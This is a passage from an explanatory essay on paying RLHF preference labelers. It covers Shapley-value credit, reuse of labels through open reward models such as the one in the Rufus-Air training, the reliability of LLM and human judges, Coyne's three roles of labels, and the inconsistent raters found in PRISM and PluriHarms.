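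Data valuation methods address the overlap between labelers' contributions. Suppose a policy wins 50 percent of comparisons without new labels, 60 percent with the answers of either of two labelers, and 62 percent with both. Leaving out one labeler lowers the win rate by only 2 points, so crediting each labeler with that drop accounts for 4 of the 12 points they added together. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what a labeler adds when their answers are added first and when they are added second. Each labeler gets the average of 10 and 2, or 6 points, and the credits add up to 12.

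Calculating the Shapley value exactly for 500 labelers would require a policy for every possible subset of them, so a developer could only sample a few subsets. The Shapley value also doesn't ensure honesty, because it only divides credit. If the second labeler copied the first one's answers, the policy trained on both sets of answers would win 60 percent of the time, and the copier would still get 5 points.

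### Which policy is the outcome?

In practice, labels pass from one project to another, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they lead to one policy whose performance the developer can measure. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model in eight stages without commissioning any new human labels. In the last stage, RLHF, the scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model trained by others. The team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but did not train on its preference labels.

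Anyone whose labels helped fit the Skywork reward model influenced Amazon's policy without dealing with Amazon. A contract that paid them based on the trained policy's performance would have to specify whether Amazon's counted. The reward model's publisher couldn't list every policy that depends on it, because anyone can download the model and use it privately.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts, which labelers did not control. When the team used the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts with the same reward model, coding and instruction following became noticeably worse. With prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. A labeler paid according to the model's performance would have earned different amounts for the same labels, depending on the developer's prompts.

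Even for a single policy, the size of the bonus depends on the baseline. On creative-writing prompts, the RLHF stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate against an older version of GPT-4 from 38.6 to 53.0 percent, a 14.4-point gain over the previous stage that the labels behind the reward model helped produce. Compared with GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model, the finished policy was 7.3 points behind, because that release reached 60.3 percent.

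A contract could name one policy, one set of prompts and one baseline before labeling starts. That would make the payment well defined, but labelers would have a reason to care only about that policy, even though their answers might affect dozens of others.

Changing the training rule avoids payments, but the reuse of labels is a problem here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues' median algorithm requires a record of which labeler gave each label. A developer that downloads a finished reward model can't take a median, because the model is a single scoring function that already combines everyone's answers. The company that trained the reward model could have taken one, but that would protect only the policies whose developers didn't then amplify or override the scores.

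### Judges who need checking themselves

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, determined the win rates in the Rufus-Air evaluation by comparing outputs. Chang and colleagues used only one judge model for each benchmark scored this way. If labelers' pay depended on these win rates, they would earn more by favoring the kinds of answers the judge tends to choose. If the judge chose long answers more often than users would, for example, labelers who honestly preferred short ones would earn less.

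Using human judges raises the question of who pays them to be careful. Suppose a policy would win 60 percent of careful comparisons, but judges answer half of them at random. The measured win rate falls to 55 percent, so labelers lose half the bonus they earned for improving on 50 percent. The assumed effect of one labeler also halves, to 0.005 percentage points, so detecting it takes 400 million comparisons instead of 100 million.

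The developer could test the judges with repeated questions and comparisons with known answers. But if these checks work well enough for judges, the developer could use them on the labelers directly and pay at once. Waiting to pay makes sense only if judging is easier to check than labeling, or if the developer can afford much better judges for a small test than for the whole dataset. The second may well be true, since a few thousand expert judgments cost less than hundreds of thousands of expert labels. In that case, though, the payment rewards labelers for predicting the experts' judgments.

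Using the reward model as the judge would be worse, because the labelers would be graded with their own labels. If a developer paid the people who labeled the reward model's training data according to its score, and they had all exaggerated in the same direction, a policy trained to match the exaggeration would score well. Chang and colleagues tracked the reward model's score on prompts from the evaluation during training, as a diagnostic, and reported the final win rates separately.

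### What a truthful label is supposed to say

Paying labelers for truthful answers requires asking them a clear question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labels, which developers often mix. Labels can extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. They can be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can be decisions about how the model should behave, which labelers have the authority to make on the public's behalf.

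The labeler who likes blunt advice but expects most users to want comfort has a third possible answer if company guidelines recommend a balance. The truthful choice depends on the labeler's role. It is the balanced output if the labeler extends the developer's judgment, the warm one if the labeler provides evidence about users, and the blunt one if the labeler speaks as a member of the public. The table lists Coyne's views on suitable checks next to the payment schemes that would fit them.

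| Role of the label | Suitable check, according to Coyne | Scheme that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Answers that the developer supplies, or agreement between labelers | Golden questions and expert review |
| Evidence about a fact | Agreement between labelers | A proper scoring rule, once the fact is known |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample or proven skill at judging the community, not agreement | A proper scoring rule, with a survey or users' choices as the outcome |
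| Authority | A random or representative sample, not agreement | A strategyproof training rule with a flat wage, or VCG charges |

Qualification tests, expert review and the client's right to reject work all resemble the first role, in which labelers apply the developer's guidelines. If developers want hired labelers for that role, much of the argument for charging them VCG payments no longer applies. Sun and colleagues' training rule would maximize the model's value to the labelers, which a developer has no reason to do when it uses them to apply its own guidelines.

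Hired labelers are also poor candidates for the fourth role. Coyne argues that labelers can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer consents to be bound by them. A broker that accepts 1 or 2 percent of applicants is selecting for skill rather than representativeness. Developers could recruit a representative panel for contested questions of value, but paying its members to match an answer key would defeat the purpose of consulting them, and charging them for influence would resemble charging people to vote.

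Coyne recommends splitting labeling into separate questions, each designed for its own purpose. A developer might ask doctors whether advice is medically correct and ask a cross-section of the public whether it is too blunt. The developer could then pay the doctors for accuracy without penalizing members of the public for unusual tastes. Most preference datasets instead ask for a single overall choice, and no payment formula can recover which question a labeler had in mind.

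### Answers without a settled preference

Some labelers may have no opinion to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied between similar prompts. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points higher than the other half did, so averaging the ratings did not cancel out the inconsistency.

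This result doesn't show that the remaining raters were right. Part of the pattern could arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The similar prompts were also not identical, so some differences in ratings may reflect real differences between the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a trained model.

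The raters also gave scores, whereas most RLHF labelers choose between outputs. Scores can change while the preference stays the same. A labeler who rates two outputs 60 and 40 one day and 80 and 60 the next still prefers the first. The 18.6 percent therefore can't be read as the share of unreliable preference labels.

One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues say that such inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the wording and the type of content, so carelessness may not fully explain them.

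The proofs of truthfulness assume that a labeler has a preference, such as a reward function, before being asked. A labeler whose choice depends on which output appears first or how the prompt describes the task has no single reward function to misreport. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses one output in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. But they object to treating all variation as weak preference, because some of it depends on features that a model shouldn't learn.

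Paying labelers for consistency doesn't ensure that their labels are truthful. A labeler with no opinion can earn the bonus by remembering an earlier answer and repeating it, and the developer then mistakes the repetition for a value the labeler holds. Consistency checks also don't detect when labelers interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can repeat their answers perfectly. In that case the developer needs clearer instructions, because a larger bonus would only make each labeler apply their own interpretation more consistently.

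A "no preference" option would let labelers say truthfully that they don't know. Survey researchers find that adding such an option greatly changes the answers people give, so forced choices may hide the fact that many labelers have no opinion. But the option is the quickest answer for a labeler who hasn't read the outputs. If a developer pays the same for it as for a choice, labelers will select it too often, and if the developer pays less, undecided labelers will go back to guessing.
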